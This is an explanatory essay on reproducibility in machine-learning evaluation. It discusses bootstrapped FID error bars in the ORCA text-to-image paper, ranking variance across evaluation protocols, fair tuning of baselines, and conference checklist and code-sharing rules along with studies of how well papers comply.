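Bootstrapping takes less computation than repeated training. It treats one set of saved images as a stand-in for everything the generator could produce. *ORCA* (Hemmat, Vali Sanian and colleagues, 2026), which describes a training method meant to help text-to-image models follow prompts with several objects and attributes, used bootstrapping because repeated training would have taken too much computation. A run of 400,000 steps took one to two days on four high-end graphics processors.

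They drew 30,000 samples at random, with replacement, from the features of 30,000 generated images, so some images appeared several times and others not at all. They computed FID for that selection, repeated the process 100 times and took the standard deviation of the scores, which was between 0.10 and 0.17 for the models they tested.

Bootstrapping images from one trained network can't measure variation between training runs. Two ORCA runs with the same nominal settings had FIDs of 16.76 and 17.32, a difference of 0.56. If sampling were the only source of variation, the standard deviation of such a difference would be about 0.14. Hemmat and colleagues acknowledge the gap and its implication for their error bars.

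This problem probably doesn't affect the paper's main result. After 200,000 steps, ORCA scored 16.65, compared with 18.57 for REG, the closest baseline. Smaller differences are less certain. The chosen value of one hyperparameter beat the next best by 1.53 with the first of the two runs, but would have beaten it by only 0.97 with the second. Bootstrapping also doesn't remove FID's sample-size bias.

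*Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (Monahan and da Silva, 2026) measures uncertainty in the ranking instead of the score. It compares three models that forecast daily air pollution at 425 European monitoring stations. One protocol trained each model on a fixed early period, and the other refitted it regularly over time. Switching protocols changed which model ranked first at 35.3% of stations.

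Small changes within a protocol had much less effect than switching protocols. Moving the end of the fixed training period changed the winner at 0.8% of stations, and shifting the refitting dates changed it at 4.9%. With nine models instead of three, switching protocols changed the winner at 60.2% of stations.

Monahan and da Silva recommend a "ranking-variance report". Authors repeat the evaluation with a few reasonable variations of their protocol and report how much the ranking changes and how often the winner changes. They then compare any difference between protocols with this variation. Every variation must use forecasts for the same days, because otherwise the effect of changing the test data can't be separated from the effect of changing the protocol. An image-generation paper could do something similar by varying the sampling seed and slightly changing the guidance factor while keeping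 the reference photographs fixed.

The report shows how easily a ranking changes, but not which protocol is right. It also depends on the variations that authors choose, and they could choose ones that are unlikely to change the ranking. Monahan and da Silva refitted every model after each change, which would take far more computation for large image generators. If an image paper varied only the sampling settings, its report would miss the effect of chance in training, which bootstrapping also misses. The method has been tried only on daily pollution forecasts.

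### Objections to rerunning baselines

Reruns take computing time, and retraining takes the most. Five full-length runs each of ORCA and one baseline would take 10 to 20 days on the four processors that Hemmat and colleagues used. Training large language models takes far more computing. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports results from single runs and explains that repeated runs are often prohibitively expensive.

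But many reruns don't involve retraining, as the leaderboard example shows. Researchers who can't afford to retrain can also claim only that one checkpoint scores better than another, not that its training method is better. The objection still holds for anyone who wants to compare training methods at large scale. Testing smaller versions of the models gives some evidence, but their ranking may not hold at full size.

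Closed commercial models are harder to re-evaluate because outsiders can't retrain them or control every setting, and a company can change or withdraw a model at any time. The best available remedy is to record the model version, date, prompts and settings, and to publish the outputs so that others can re-score them later. Many studies don't provide the materials for this. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) covers 85 software engineering articles, and only 18 of them came with a research artefact, such as code or data. Even with saved outputs, the comparison describes a service on a particular date, and nobody can rerun it once the model is withdrawn.

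A rerun can also be unfair to the baseline, because authors know their own method better and have more reason to tune it. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends describing the tuning procedure and applying it to baselines too. Hemmat and colleagues used the released settings for their two main baselines, which were designed for generating images from class labels rather than text. For their own method, ORCA, they tried four values of one hyperparameter, four positions in the network and five weights for its extra training objective. In short runs, changing the weight alone moved ORCA's FID between 27.61 and 32.52. Similar tuning might have improved the baseline REG and narrowed ORCA's 1.92-point lead over it.

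Authors can reduce uneven tuning by reporting how many tuning trials each method received and asking a baseline's developers to check its settings. When a copied score and a rerun use the same protocol but disagree, reporting both shows readers that the rerun may have gone wrong. These steps don't prove that every method was tuned with equal effort, so independent comparisons remain more convincing.

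Another objection is that developers will optimise for any fixed protocol, as some already have by training generators to minimise FID directly. Benchmark maintainers can add a second metric, keep some test data secret and require developers to disclose training on the metric. NeurIPS includes safeguards against overfitting and gaming among its criteria for competitions. Secret data only slows this optimisation, though, because developers can learn something about the data from every score they receive. Letting authors choose their own protocols doesn't solve the problem either, since they can pick ones that suit their models.

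Changing a protocol to prevent such optimisation, or to fix a mistake, means new scores can't be compared directly with older ones. Maintainers can number each version and score the leading models under both the old and new ones, much as the clean-fid leaderboard lists old and corrected FIDs side by side. Re-scoring a model requires its weights or generated images, so a model for which neither survives can't be scored under the new version. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, studied five leading machine learning and computer vision conferences and found that the share of accepted papers with public weights fell in 2025.

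### What conferences require

Conference rules on reproducibility are mostly general and leave authors to decide which details of a generative model's evaluation matter. In 2026, NeurIPS requires a checklist with every main-track paper and encourages but doesn't require authors to submit code. The checklist covers training and test details and error bars. Authors can answer "yes" on error bars whether they retrained their model or only resampled its images, provided they state which kind of variation they measured. Hemmat and colleagues answered "yes" based on their bootstrap.

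The rules are stricter for papers about evaluation itself. NeurIPS's 2026 reviewer guidelines for these papers require code when the main contribution is a reusable tool, such as a benchmarking platform. For a new benchmark, they strongly encourage code, and reviewers consider whether another team could rerun the benchmark from the paper. Authors who don't provide code must explain why. Answering "no" to a checklist question is typically not a reason to reject a paper under the guidelines.

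NeurIPS has also made it easier to publish re-evaluations. Its evaluation track has a category for replication studies and audits of earlier evaluations. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026), the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge is an official track at the conference for the first time. Papers must first pass review at the journal TMLR, and failed reproductions are as welcome as successful ones. This gives researchers more reason to do work that conferences have often undervalued because it doesn't introduce a new method.

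Other conferences differ in how much they check. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, the database conference VLDB requires code, while ICLR, CVPR and ICCV encourage it but don't require reviewers to read it. MLSys' *Call for Artifact Evaluations* for 2026 describes an optional check after acceptance, in which evaluators test whether a paper's code works and reproduces the key results.

### Do papers comply?

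In 2025, the language-processing conference EMNLP published the checklists of its accepted papers. Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* One checklist item covers whether a result is a single run, a mean or a maximum, which readers need to know to judge a small gap between scores. Jinnath and Zhao judged 44.9% of the explanations for "no" answers to be poor or in bad faith, often because they were very short or empty. In 6% of the checklists, some answers contradicted others.

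These figures measure how carefully authors filled in the form, not how many papers contain the information. Authors can wrongly answer "yes", or honestly answer "no" but explain it poorly. Longer explanations don't prove that the experiments were better. In 2024, NeurIPS tested an AI assistant that gave authors feedback on their checklists. When authors changed an explanation, they at least doubled its length more than half the time.

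Hicsonmez and colleagues found that about 40% to 50% of papers had public code, depending on the conference, and that the share fell at all five conferences in 2025. Even with public code, a rerun may fail. *ReproRepo* (2026) collected 7,553 reproducibility problems that users had reported for 1,149 papers, selected from 12,686. The other papers aren't necessarily easier to reproduce, because users report problems only with code they try to run.

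*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) cites an earlier study of nearly 750 machine learning papers from computer security conferences. Only 40% included materials such as code, and 44% of those ran successfully, so about 18% of the papers had working materials. Introducing committees to check these materials brought no statistically significant improvement.

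A clear written description helps even when code is available. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe an attempt to reproduce 255 papers without using the authors' code. It succeeded for 63.5% of them. Readability, including clear implementation details, was the best predictor of success. When the original authors helped, the success rate rose to 85%.

Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that authors submit their result files and metric code so that a reviewer can recompute the scores. In a test with five experienced reviewers, checking a short script took about 5 minutes and a longer one took 45 minutes to an hour. For an image paper, this would mean re-scoring the submitted results, which would catch a wrong reference file or a copying mistake, but not forged outputs, an unfair guidance search or a poorly tuned baseline.

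Keita and Homan want an independent service to sign a record of each experiment while it runs, so that authors can't change the results later. Their system also counts the runs it observes, including failed ones, so a reader could see that a published score was the best of ten runs. Authors could still hide attempts by running them outside the system.
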